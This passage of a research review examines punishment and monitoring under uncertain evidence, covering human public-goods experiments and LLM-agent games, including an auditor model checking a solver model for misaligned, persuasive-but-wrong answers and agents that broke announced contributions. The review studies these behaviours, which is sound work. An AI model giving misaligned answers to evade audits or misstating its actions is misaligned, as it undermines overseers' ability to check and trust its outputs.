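For deliberate violations, the designer picks a tolerable rate of bad posts, β\*, and the scheme pays 1/β\* tokens per find. With β\* at 5%, a find earns 20 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post. The system also decides at random, after each submission, whether to call for a monitor. It does so with probability 1 − 1/κ, which leaves authors indifferent between good and bad posts. If the observed share of bad posts, β, drifts away from the target, the probability becomes

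1 − β\*/(βκ)

With κ = 2, the system normally has half of all posts checked. That share rises to 75% if 10% of posts are bad and falls to 37.5% if only 4% are. The lower rate is designed to encourage violations when they become too rare to keep the monitors paid, which Alechina and colleagues themselves call perverse. A randomly chosen agent pays for each bad post found, which keeps the number of tokens constant and stops two agents from profiting by planting bad posts for each other to find. With enough patient agents, the scheme is an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens stayed close to the predicted distribution, but the agents followed a fixed rule for volunteering, so the simulations tested the token supply rather than the incentives.

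The scheme assumes that a check always reveals a violation and produces proof that others can verify with almost no effort. If a check caught only a share ρ of bad posts, the checking rate would have to rise to (1 − 1/κ)/ρ. With κ = 2 and ρ = 50%, monitors would have to check every post. If ρ were any lower, even checking every post would not deter violations, because losing the post is the only penalty.

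### An auditor that learns from its rewards

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to training language models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to audit the answer. The solver has some extra gain Ω from a misaligned answer, such as one that is persuasive but wrong. It receives r_A if its answer passes and r_M if an audit exposes a misaligned one. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, pays r_audit for every audit and loses a further r_fp if the answer was good. In the mixed equilibrium,

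share of misaligned answers = (r_fp + r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

A harsher punishment lowers r_M and with it the audit rate, but does not change the share of misaligned answers. That share has the same form as the threshold at which A was willing to punish, (H + c)/(B + H), and with the same values it is 60%. The share is this high because the auditor has no log to narrow down the suspects, and every audit of a good answer counts as a false positive. A larger penalty for false positives raises the equilibrium share of misaligned answers but does not change the chance that a good answer is audited.

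Li and colleagues write that players in the irrigation game typically converge to the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues find that the mixed equilibrium in their own game is generally not a stable attractor, so models that learn gradually may not settle there. They therefore let a controller change the rewards during training, so that the solver stays aligned and the auditor keeps its incentive to check. They expect free-riding and cascades of false positives when there are several auditors.

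In their experiment, one copy of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, acted as the solver, which wrote a program or abstained, and another acted as the auditor, which wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. With changing rewards, the share of wrong programs on held-out problems fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% under two fixed reward schemes and at 62% when the solver trained alone. On a separate benchmark, the share was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but the solver trained with changing rewards abstained much more often and solved fewer problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. The figures measure the solver's mistakes rather than the auditor's effort, so they do not show whether auditors check less as mistakes become rare.

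Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. An agent whose weights no longer change would have to conclude from its instructions and observations that a check is not worth making.

### Fishing villages of language models

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates villagers who fish from a shared lake. In each round, a villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the remaining fish stock. The villager eats a fixed amount and dies if its savings fall below zero. The remaining fish then reproduce.

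The first villagers were simple programs in groups of ten. Each picked a random peer and inspected it with some probability. If the peer's catch exceeded the group's limit, the inspector punished it with a separate probability, which lowered the inspector's own payoff. The limit was the median of the villagers' proposals. Villagers also tended to copy the effort, inspection probability and preferred limit of richer peers, but not their probability of punishing.

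When the researchers switched punishment off in round 15, the stock ran down faster. Heavier penalties generally helped the villages survive longer at moderate growth rates. But inspecting is free in this model, and the listed parameters make punishing free too, although the model's description gives it a positive cost. With those settings, villagers save nothing by checking less. The paper also describes selfish villagers as punishing less than altruistic ones, but its parameters make the selfish villagers punish 40–50% of violations and the altruistic ones at most 10%.

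For the language-model villagers, the researchers replaced these inspection and punishment rules with a prompt. In it, they tell each villager that it observes everyone's fishing effort and total payoff, give the size of the penalty and the cost of punishing, and ask whether to punish anyone who violates the villager's personal strategy or the community's policy. The model must reply with only one villager's number or "N/A". The paper's description of the method instead mentions a summary of a few randomly chosen peers, but either way the villagers get accurate information at no cost.

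The villagers judge compliance against a written policy that they propose and vote on. One proposal from villagers running on DeepSeek-R1 set effort at 0.6 but allowed "flexibility for those needing adjustments to maintain positive payoffs". A hungry villager fishing at 0.7 might be breaking this policy or using its exception. The villagers may therefore disagree about whether someone broke the policy, even though they all see the effort correctly.

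Gupta and colleagues compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and models from the Llama family. They gave the villagers altruistic, selfish or mixed starting beliefs and ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish stock collapsed or any villager starved. With slow regrowth, the larger models lasted longer when they started altruistic, while the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. With fast regrowth, DeepSeek-R1 significantly outlasted all the others and often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic villages of smaller models fished too little and starved, so a short run does not necessarily mean enforcement failed.

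The researchers then removed the vote, the information about peers' success, or both, for three of the models. Villages with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Villages with only the vote lasted 27, and 38 if they started out selfish. A shared rule seems to help, but villagers could punish in every condition, so the comparison does not show what punishment contributed.

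Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the language-model villagers punished one another, or whether they punished those who broke the policy. In the sample of policies they print, DeepSeek-R1's villagers first call for penalties in round 50, and GPT-4o's never do. Restraint, indifference or a lack of violations could explain these late or absent calls for penalties, and readers cannot tell which from the survival times without punishment rates.

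## How people punish when they cannot be sure who defected

Economists who run public goods games with people record every punishment, and several have deliberately added errors to the information participants see. Their experiments provide a baseline for judging how AI agents behave.

### Severe punishment with accurate and faulty records

Ambrus and Greiner had 339 students in Sydney play in fixed groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 20 points or contributed them all, which gave every member of the group 10. A player who kept the points earned 10 more than by contributing, while each of the others earned 10 less. Some groups could not punish. In others, each point a player spent on punishment took 3 points from the target, or 6 in a strong version that could push the target's earnings for the round below zero. About half the groups saw accurate records of who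 had contributed, and the rest saw records that missed about 10% of contributions.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Standard (1 removes 3) | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong (1 removes 6) | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records are accurate, severe punishment helps because the threat alone is soon enough to keep people contributing. Non-contributors gained 10 points by not contributing but lost only about 4 on average under standard punishment, compared with about 10 under strong punishment. Groups with strong punishment quickly reached almost full contribution and then hardly punished at all.

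With faulty records, false accusations and punishment continued throughout the game. Under standard punishment, players earned 19.1 points per round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment raised contributions enough to offset the losses it caused, but earnings were only about the same as without punishment. It is less certain that players earned less under standard punishment than under none. The difference is not significant in a comparison of group averages (p = 0.32), but it is in a regression on individual rounds.

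Under the standard version, contributors received about a fifth of all punishment points. More than half of those points went to contributors whose records correctly showed a contribution, so wrong records were not the main reason contributors were punished. These estimates assume that contributors wrongly listed as free riders received as much punishment as other players listed as free riders.

### How far people held back

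People mostly kept punishing when they could not be sure who had defected. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), as van Miltenburg and colleagues describe it, each contribution had a 10% or 50% chance of appearing as a random amount, and players still punished. They punished some cooperators by mistake, which reduced cooperation.

Ambrus and Greiner's players, if anything, punished apparent free riders harder when records were faulty. In the standard version, an apparent free rider received 2.2 punishment points with faulty records and 1.3 with accurate ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Players may have been more cautious in the strong version, where a mistaken punishment harms the target more. In the first round of that version, apparent free riders received 1.4 points with faulty records and 3.0 with accurate ones.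 But that comparison rests on one round with 54 participants in each condition, and the two averages were almost equal over the whole game.

Fischer and colleagues had 240 students in Bonn play 30 rounds in groups of five, in which four members could contribute and the fifth only shared in the proceeds. Records of contributions were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group, and an incorrect record showed some other amount at random. In some groups the four contributors could punish one another, and in others only the fifth member could punish, both at the usual rate of 1 to 3.

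Peers punished more when records of contributions were 75% accurate than when they were fully accurate. At 50% accuracy they punished about as much as with fully accurate records, even though contributions were lower and there was more free riding to punish. As accuracy fell, they also punished less selectively. In the researchers' regression, which held other factors constant, a peer who appeared to have contributed less than the punisher received about eight times as many punishment points as one who appeared to have contributed the same when records were fully accurate. This fell to six times at 75% accuracy and less than twice at 50%. People evidently noticed that the records were unreliable, but they did not stop punishing.

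Central punishers did not single out above-average contributors at any level of accuracy, whereas peers did when records were fully accurate or 50% accurate. Fischer and colleagues suggest that a punisher who cannot contribute has no generous rivals to resent or feuds to pursue. However, contributions were no higher under central punishment than under peer punishment, and at 75% accuracy they were lower in the second half of the game. With only eight groups in each condition, the study could have missed smaller differences.

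*Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that people hesitate to punish. In the experiment, 475 students in Hangzhou played in groups of five and could spend 1 point to take 4 from a peer. About half of the students made all-or-nothing contributions, and the figures below come from their groups. Where records were faulty, 10% of choices were misreported, in both directions.

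In the first four rounds with peer punishment, contributors who saw accurate records gave each apparent free rider about 0.94 more punishment points than each apparent contributor. With faulty records, this gap was 38% smaller, even though a record of free riding was still fairly reliable. Just over half the players contributed, so by Bayes' rule about 88% of apparent free riders really were free riders.

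Players seem to have kept punishing but made the punishments smaller. Over all rounds with peer punishment, and after correcting for the 10% errors, about 78% of apparent free riders received at least one punishment point, the same share as with accurate records. But the average punishment fell from 3.0 points to about 2.3.

Markussen and colleagues call this hesitation "scruples" and explain it with a model in which people dislike earning either less or more than others. Punishing a free rider closes a gap in earnings, but punishing a contributor by mistake opens one. Scruples therefore weaken punishment when noise makes harsher penalties necessary.

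Other details of the experiment make concern about harming the innocent a less convincing explanation. Free riders sometimes punish contributors, and with faulty records they did this less too, by about 70% in the first four rounds. Players who want to hurt contributors are unlikely to be worried about harming the innocent, but a record that may point at the wrong person is less useful to them. Groups with faulty records also had more free riders, so punishing each of them as heavily would have cost more. The drop in punishment by contributors was no longer significant in later rounds, though by then the only groups using peer punishment were those that had voted for it.

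In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players punish by defecting, results conflict on whether noise makes players more lenient. Markussen and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, who found that players more often let a defection pass when chance could have altered the other player's intended move. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) also found more leniency when each player received a private, noisy signal. But Evans and Sesmero found that noise made players less forgiving, perhaps because fluctuating payoffs left them too unsure of their partner to risk leniency.

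### Requiring agreement before punishing

Van Miltenburg and colleagues expected people to punish more freely if a punishment needed several votes, since voting would filter out mistakes. They tested this with 252 participants in Utrecht, who played in groups of six that changed every round. Punishing cost 2 points and took 6 from the target, and in half of the sessions each observer misread about 20% of choices.

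When players decided alone, the errors had no clear effect on how often they punished apparent defectors. The estimated effect is a rise of 6 percentage points, but the margin of error includes a substantial drop. When a punishment needed two or three votes, players who saw noisy information were about 70 percentage points less likely to vote to punish an apparent defector than players who saw accurate information.

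| Rule | Change in cooperation, accurate information | Change in cooperation, noisy information |
|---|---|---|
| Each player decides alone | +42 points | +30 points |
| Two votes needed | +71 points | −3 points |
| Three votes needed | +77 points | +4 points |

The changes are in percentage points relative to earlier rounds without punishment, and the last two figures for noisy information are not statistically significant.

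Players held back least when deciding alone. If they were trying to protect cooperators, they should have held back most then, because no one else could block a mistaken punishment. Saving points is not an obvious explanation either, since players lost no points when a vote failed. Players saw only the punishments that went through, so they may have concluded that nobody else was trying to punish and given up.

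Ambrus and Greiner found the opposite in a 2015 working paper, in which majority voting increased cooperation with and without errors. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point to several differences in design. Ambrus and Greiner's groups had five members and stayed together, errors affected only 10% of contributions, and the whole group shared the cost of any punishment. Everyone also saw the same record, which may matter a great deal because it makes agreement easier. Neither team tested these differences separately.

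### What the errors cost

The size of a penalty can also be uncertain, even when the evidence is clear. In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021), participants saw exactly what everyone else contributed, but in some conditions the size of the penalty was random. The 320 online participants, from 41 countries, played 20 rounds in groups of four. In the control condition, a unit spent on punishment always took 3 units from the target. In the noisiest condition, it took anything from 0 to 6, averaging 3.

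Average earnings fell 45%, from 10.1 units per round to 5.6. The share of players who punished somebody in a given round rose from 35% to 53%. The share who contributed at least 8 of their 10 units fell from 62% to 31%, and many contributed about half. Players always knew who had contributed, so mistaken accusations cannot explain these losses.

Noise can lower earnings by reducing contributions or by increasing the amount that punishment destroys. The averages from three of the experiments are enough to estimate each effect, because a contribution adds a known amount to the group's earnings and a punishment removes a known amount.

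| Experiment | Earnings without and with noise | Lost through lower contributions | Lost through more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrus and Greiner, standard punishment | 23.7 and 19.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Salahshour and colleagues, noisiest condition | 10.1 and 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Markussen and colleagues, peer punishment | 33.7 and 26.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

In Sydney and online, people punished more under noise, and the punishment caused most of the loss in earnings. In Hangzhou, they punished each apparent free rider less, and most of the loss came from lower contributions. During the first four rounds of peer punishment in Hangzhou, before any group had voted, punishment reduced earnings slightly less with faulty records than with accurate ones, so lower contributions account for the entire loss in those rounds. Punishing less spared some players a punishment but did not protect the group's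 earnings. When records were accurate, a free rider in Hangzhou could expect to lose 11.2 points more to punishment than a contributor, which nearly cancelled the 12 points gained by free riding. With faulty records, the difference was only 6.8 points.

On the same assumption as before, punishing contributors by mistake directly destroyed only about 0.4 of the 4.6 points lost per round in Sydney, while heavier punishment of actual free riders destroyed about 2.6. In Hangzhou, errors raised the share of contributors who were punished from 12% to 22%.

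Mistaken punishment could do more harm by discouraging contributors, but the studies disagree on whether it does. In Ambrus and Greiner's study, contributors cooperated less after being punished, though the effect was weaker if their contribution had been recorded wrongly. In the Utrecht study, punishment discouraged cooperators when information was accurate but had no significant effect when it was noisy, perhaps because they attributed the punishment to error. In the Bonn study, above-average contributors reduced their contributions whether or not they had been punished, but reduced them more after heavy punishment.

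Retaliation probably adds to the losses, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Salahshour and colleagues found that players spent more on punishment after being punished in the previous round. Players could not recognise one another between rounds, so they could not reliably aim revenge at whoever had punished them. In the noisiest condition, more than half of the extra spending on punishment was directed at players who had contributed more than the punisher. The researchers suspect that erratic penalties seem unfair and provoke spite, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

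### Choosing between peers and an automatic fine

People who dislike punishing on doubtful evidence could leave punishment to a formal rule. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran studied this choice in 2014, using accurate information, and found that many groups preferred peer punishment even to a fine large enough to deter free riding. Slightly under 60% of participants chose the fine when running it cost each of them 2 points per round, while a large majority chose peer punishment when running the fine cost 8. In 2016 the three reported that errors significantly weakened the deterrent effect of formal penalties, but participants in that study could not choose between the two systems.

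In the Hangzhou experiment, each group tried four rounds of peer punishment and four with an automatic fine, then voted four times, each time choosing which to use for the next four rounds. The fine took 16 points from every player recorded as a free rider, and each player paid 3 points per round to maintain it. Even when 10% of the records were wrong, free riding raised a player's expected fine by 16 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 12.8 points, slightly more than the 12 points the player gained by free riding.

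| Records used for peer punishment | Records used for the fine | Votes won by the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | About 50% |
| Faulty | Accurate | Over 90% |
| Accurate | Faulty | About 30% |
| Faulty | Faulty | About 70% |

Groups favoured whichever system had the better records, and errors seemed to hurt peer punishment more than the fine. But each row covers only 11 or 12 groups, and with all four votes combined, only the rise to over 90% differs significantly from the result with accurate records. The shift towards the fine when both systems had errors is therefore tentative, although a parallel experiment with flexible contributions showed a similar shift, which was significant in the last two votes.

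Errors reduced earnings by about 20% under peer punishment and 12% under the fine, which explains part of the preference. But when Markussen and colleagues controlled for what each group had earned under the two systems, about half of the effect on voting remained. They attribute this half to a dislike of deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent, and to a feeling that a mistaken punishment from a peer is a kind of betrayal. They did not measure either feeling, so this explanation is an interpretation.

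Some groups preferred punishment based on accurate records even when it had earned them less. When only the fine was subject to errors, players had averaged 30.1 points per round with the fine and 27.5 with peer punishment, yet about 60% of groups chose peer punishment in the first vote. They may have objected to fining contributors by mistake, or expected peer punishment to improve with practice, as it later did.

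No group could vote to abolish punishment altogether. Where both systems had errors, players earned 33.3 points per round in the first four rounds, which had no punishment, and less later under either system. Those early earnings overstate how well players would do without punishment over a longer game, because contributions were already falling and most players were free riding by the fourth round.

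## How AI agents punish when they can see who defected

Low punishment under faulty records suggests restraint only if the same agent punishes readily when it can see who defected. People generally do, as the experiments with accurate records showed. Language models vary much more, and some spend tokens on punishment without targeting free riders.

### Rewards in place of punishment

In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, seven agents play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups. Members of the sanctioning group can reward and punish one another after seeing what each member contributed, but members of the other group cannot. Each agent then puts up to 20 tokens into its own group's pool, which has the same multiplier of 1.6 as the shared-pool example. In the second stage, each agent has another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning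 group can spend on rewards, which cost 1 token and give 1, or on punishments at the usual rate of 1 to 3. The records are accurate, and the prompt includes no goal and no guidance on how much to contribute.

The researchers tested four traditional models, which answer directly, and five versions of reasoning models, which first work through a problem at length. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding.

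| Model | Mean contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per member per round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | Under 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Nearly 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
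| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 3.8 |

The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the other figures come from five runs each. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Every model gave more rewards than punishments. In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that language models reach similar levels of cooperation in a different way, and they question whether the models understand deterrence at all.

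The comparison is less clear than it looks because the four traditional models had no free riders to punish. Many of the o1-mini free riders had probably joined the group where nobody could punish them. One such agent justified contributing nothing by noting that its group had no way to enforce cooperation.

The ratio also doesn't show how much agents punished. The last column of the table estimates this from the published averages. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the total stays the same. Each token spent on punishment reduces the total by four, one from the punisher and three from the target. If nobody punished, agents who contributed c tokens on average would earn 40 + 0.6c per round. Llama agents would have earned 51.2, but they earned 46.8. If punishment accounts for the whole gap, they spent an average of about 1.1 tokens each per round on it.

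By this estimate, GPT-4o agents hardly punished, while GPT-4o-mini agents in the sanctioning group spent about as much on punishment as o1-mini agents did. None of the GPT-4o-mini agents free rode, so all of their punishment fell on agents that had contributed more than 5 tokens, and 83% of their contributions were 15 tokens or more. Whether this punishment was antisocial depends on how much the agents were supposed to contribute, which they were not told.

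These differences affect how to interpret any later test with faulty records. If GPT-4o agents didn't punish a suspected free rider, they might just be behaving as they do with accurate records. A drop in punishment by GPT-4o-mini agents would be more informative, but it could also mean that they were punishing contributors less.

The agents might favour rewards as a way to conserve tokens rather than out of leniency. If the ratio counts tokens, Llama agents gave away nearly all of their 20 tokens as rewards in each round. An agent loses nothing this way as long as it receives as much as it gives. But rewards that go to every agent give none of them a reason to contribute.

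The threat of punishment does not seem to be why Llama agents kept contributing. When the researchers cut the effect of a punishment from 3 tokens to 1, average contributions stayed at 18.8 tokens. When they instead tripled the cost of punishing, contributions were 18.5. In the same two tests, o1-mini agents contributed 6.1 and 3.3, compared with 5.4 originally. Each variation was run once.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into 15 categories. Among the models whose cooperation grew over time, 85% of the explanations for rewards and punishments mentioned encouraging cooperation, and 35% mentioned fairness or morality. About 31% mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, even though the agents' labels changed every round, so no one could trace a punisher to retaliate against. None of the categories covers doubt about who did what, so a repeat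 of the experiment with faulty records would need to add one.

### Small models that punish contributors

Some models spend tokens on punishment but choose the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 with people. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. The models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are all small enough to run on the researcher's own hardware.

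Groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In one condition, agents could then assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point again took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. In the models, it slightly lowered contributions at every size.

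| Parameters (billions) | Change in final contribution | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The targeting slope measures how much more punishment an agent receives for each extra token it contributes. At a slope of 0.62, an agent that contributes 10 tokens more than another receives about 6 more punishment points and so loses about 18 more tokens. Punishing high contributors discourages the contributions that punishment is supposed to protect. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors, and even with that model contributions fell by half a token.

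When people punish contributors, a common explanation is that free riders are taking revenge for being punished themselves. Teo tested for this by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size, so retaliation explains almost none of the behaviour. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The 7-billion model targeted low contributors in the first round and began targeting high contributors only later.

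The prompt may be part of the problem because it lists each member's contribution and allows the agent to punish any member, but does not state that members ought to contribute. A small model might fail to work out what counts as a violation, or simply assign large numbers of points in response to large contributions. Calling the points "deductions" or "fees" instead of punishment had no consistent effect on contributions. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, rather than its name, lowers cooperation. But the models also seem to have learned little during the game, since even without punishment their contributions stayed flat or rose while people's declined.

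Teo treats the targeting results as secondary and in need of replication, because the slopes changed direction between model sizes and varied considerably with the wording. The software that read the agents' replies counted any it could not interpret as zero punishment, so the true amounts may be higher. The slopes would be largely unaffected only if unreadable replies were about equally common however much the target had contributed. The study is a working draft. It covers one family of models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about how larger models choose their targets.

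### Punishing on instruction

Language models can accurately identify violators when a prompt specifies whom to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated eight agents who meet in two groups of four, in a pub and a café, and split the bill equally. Ordering the premium meal passes part of its cost on to the others, so choosing the budget meal counts as cooperation.

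Each agent ran on Llama-3-70B and had one of four strategies written into its prompt. Easygoing cooperators ordered the budget meal and never punished. Cooperator-punishers ordered the budget meal and punished agents that did not. Moralists did the same but also punished agents that failed to punish. Reluctant cooperators ordered the premium meal until another agent punished them, and the budget meal from then on.

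The agents ordered the meal that their strategy required every time, and the researchers describe their choice of punishment targets as highly reliable. But this measures whether a model can follow an instruction, not how often it would punish if the prompt left the choice open. A moralist punishes a premium order because its prompt says to, and it would forgive just as reliably if the prompt said to forgive. The result does show that failures to punish in other experiments need not come from an inability to read the record, at least for a model of this size.

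In two of their six simulations, Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the model choose the size of the penalties. Reluctant cooperators took over in both, in one case by the second of ten rounds. When the researchers fixed the penalty at three or six times the punisher's cost, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators. The researchers suggest that the model picked penalties too small to deter. That would be some evidence that the model is lenient or bad at arithmetic, but they do not report the penalties it chose.

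The speed of the takeover owes a lot to the rule by which strategies spread. After each meal, an agent compares its earnings π_A with those of a randomly chosen agent B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^−(π_B − π_A))

An agent copies another's strategy about 95% of the time if the other has earned 3 more. A strategy that earns slightly more can therefore spread through eight agents in a few rounds. If the two have earned the same, the agent still switches half the time, which explains why some simulations kept drifting between two punishing strategies. The researchers ran only one simulation for each combination of starting strategies and penalties, so chance could account for some of the outcomes. They call the study preliminary.

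### Managers with full information

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a single manager the power to punish in groups of five. The manager sees every contribution, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments, each of which removes 3 from a worker, and up to 10 on rewards, each of which adds 3. The manager pays for both out of its own earnings, and every agent is prompted to earn as much as it can.

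The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. In groups of Grok agents, cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. In groups of Qwen agents, it rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating.

Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement for these gains, but only the groups with a manager could send messages. In a separate experiment with messages but no manager, cooperation reached 95% among Grok agents and 62% among Qwen agents. Messaging might therefore account for most of the improvement.

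Their groups of five different models allow a fairer comparison, since the agents could talk in both conditions. With an elected manager, all six combinations of models cooperated in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the five combinations that included Qwen cooperated in only 80.5–90% of cases, while the one without Qwen stayed at 99.5%. A manager thus seems to raise cooperation when a group contains an unreliable member. However, the groups without a manager ran only twice each, and the researchers report averages without any measure of variation between runs.

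A manager can also raise cooperation without punishing anyone, if the threat of punishment is enough. The clearest evidence of what managers did comes from an experiment in which one model managed four workers running on another. Qwen workers contributed in 92.5% of cases under Claude, 95% under Grok and 91% under GPT-4o. Over two runs of 20 rounds with each manager, workers gave nothing on about 34 occasions in total. The manager could see each of these, but the results table lists no punishments.

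At face value, these managers let every known violation go unpunished. They could not have doubted the record or left the punishment to another agent, so the most likely explanations would be saving tokens and indifference. A manager might also have thought a warning was enough.

But the zeros for punishment may reflect missing data. The table lists no rewards either, yet it gives a group of Grok workers under Claude a gain of 1,520 tokens. That is more than the 1,200 tokens five agents would gain from the pool by contributing everything for 20 rounds instead of nothing. Seyedin and colleagues also describe Grok as a manager that enforces through punishment alone, which does not fit a record of zero punishments.

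Another experiment varied how much the workers learned about punishment. Normally, everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. In a hidden version, only the punished worker saw this. In an anonymous version, the punished worker saw that it had lost tokens but received no explanation. The experiment measured how often an agent contributed much less or more than it had publicly announced.

Among Claude agents, such broken announcements rose from 0% to 0.6% in the hidden version and 2.0% in the anonymous one. Among Grok agents, they rose from 0% to 2.6% and 4.3% respectively, and among GPT-4o agents they reached 2.4% when punishment was anonymous. Qwen agents broke about 21% of their announcements whether punishment was open or anonymous. Differences of two or three points are small for so few runs, and the researchers advise caution. They also give figures for Gemini and DeepSeek, although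 their description of the experiment lists only the other four models.

The manager saw every contribution in all three versions, so the experiment tests the effects of accountability, not of uncertain evidence. It is still relevant to what an agent can learn from a penalty, because a worker that loses tokens without explanation cannot be sure that anyone punished it, or why. A compliant agent penalised because of a faulty log would face the same uncertainty.

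### How agents learn whom to punish

Language models acquire ideas about fairness from their training text, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning start without any and learn from the rewards that follow their actions. As they learn, these agents can punish mistakenly even when every action is visible.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studied five such agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent used a small neural network to decide whether to punish, based on both players' last moves. The players could punish each other under direct punishment, while a bystander judged each of them under third-party punishment. The researchers called punishing a defector "just" and punishing a cooperator "unjust".

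An agent lost 10 points when it punished another, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points in one version of the game and 12 in another. Punishing a defector therefore meant a net loss of 3 points in the first version and a net gain of 2 in the second, while punishing an agent that had not defected always meant a loss of 10. In the first version the agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed, even though punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. Poor evidence was not the reason they failed to punish, since they had perfect evidence of who had defected.

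In the second version, the agents learned both to punish and to cooperate. Under direct punishment, however, they first spent a long period punishing cooperators, who had little reason to keep cooperating during that time. Punishing defectors became more common only after about 140 of the 2,000 training episodes, and cooperation began to rise sharply around episode 350.

Random exploration is one cause. An agent must try an action to learn its value, so these agents made 89% of their decisions at random at the beginning. With only two options, that would lead them to punish about 44% of the time, whatever the target had done. The random share of punishment decisions never fell below 20%, so an agent that had learned to spare cooperators would still punish them 10% of the time. Many of the experiments with faulty records had the same false positive rate. Yet Dasgupta and Musolesi found that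 direct punishers ended up punishing almost only defectors, so their published figures may leave out exploratory moves.

The payoffs provide another cause. Suppose an agent has not yet learned to tell defectors from cooperators and punishes everyone. If a share x of its targets defected, it earns on average

2x − 10(1 − x)

Indiscriminate punishment yields a net gain when more than 83% of targets defected, so an agent has only a weak incentive to choose its targets more carefully when nearly everyone defects. The incentive grows as cooperation spreads, because the agent makes more mistakes and loses 10 points for each one.

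Under third-party punishment, cooperation emerged sooner and reached a higher level, but some unjust punishment remained. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became scarce before the agents had seen enough of them to learn what just punishment looks like. This is only a partial explanation, since agents in a cooperative population have many chances to learn that punishing a cooperator lowers their own reward. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but had the lowest total reward, because each interaction gave agents two chances to punish someone by mistake. The game also defines violations for the agents by giving a bonus only for punishing defectors.

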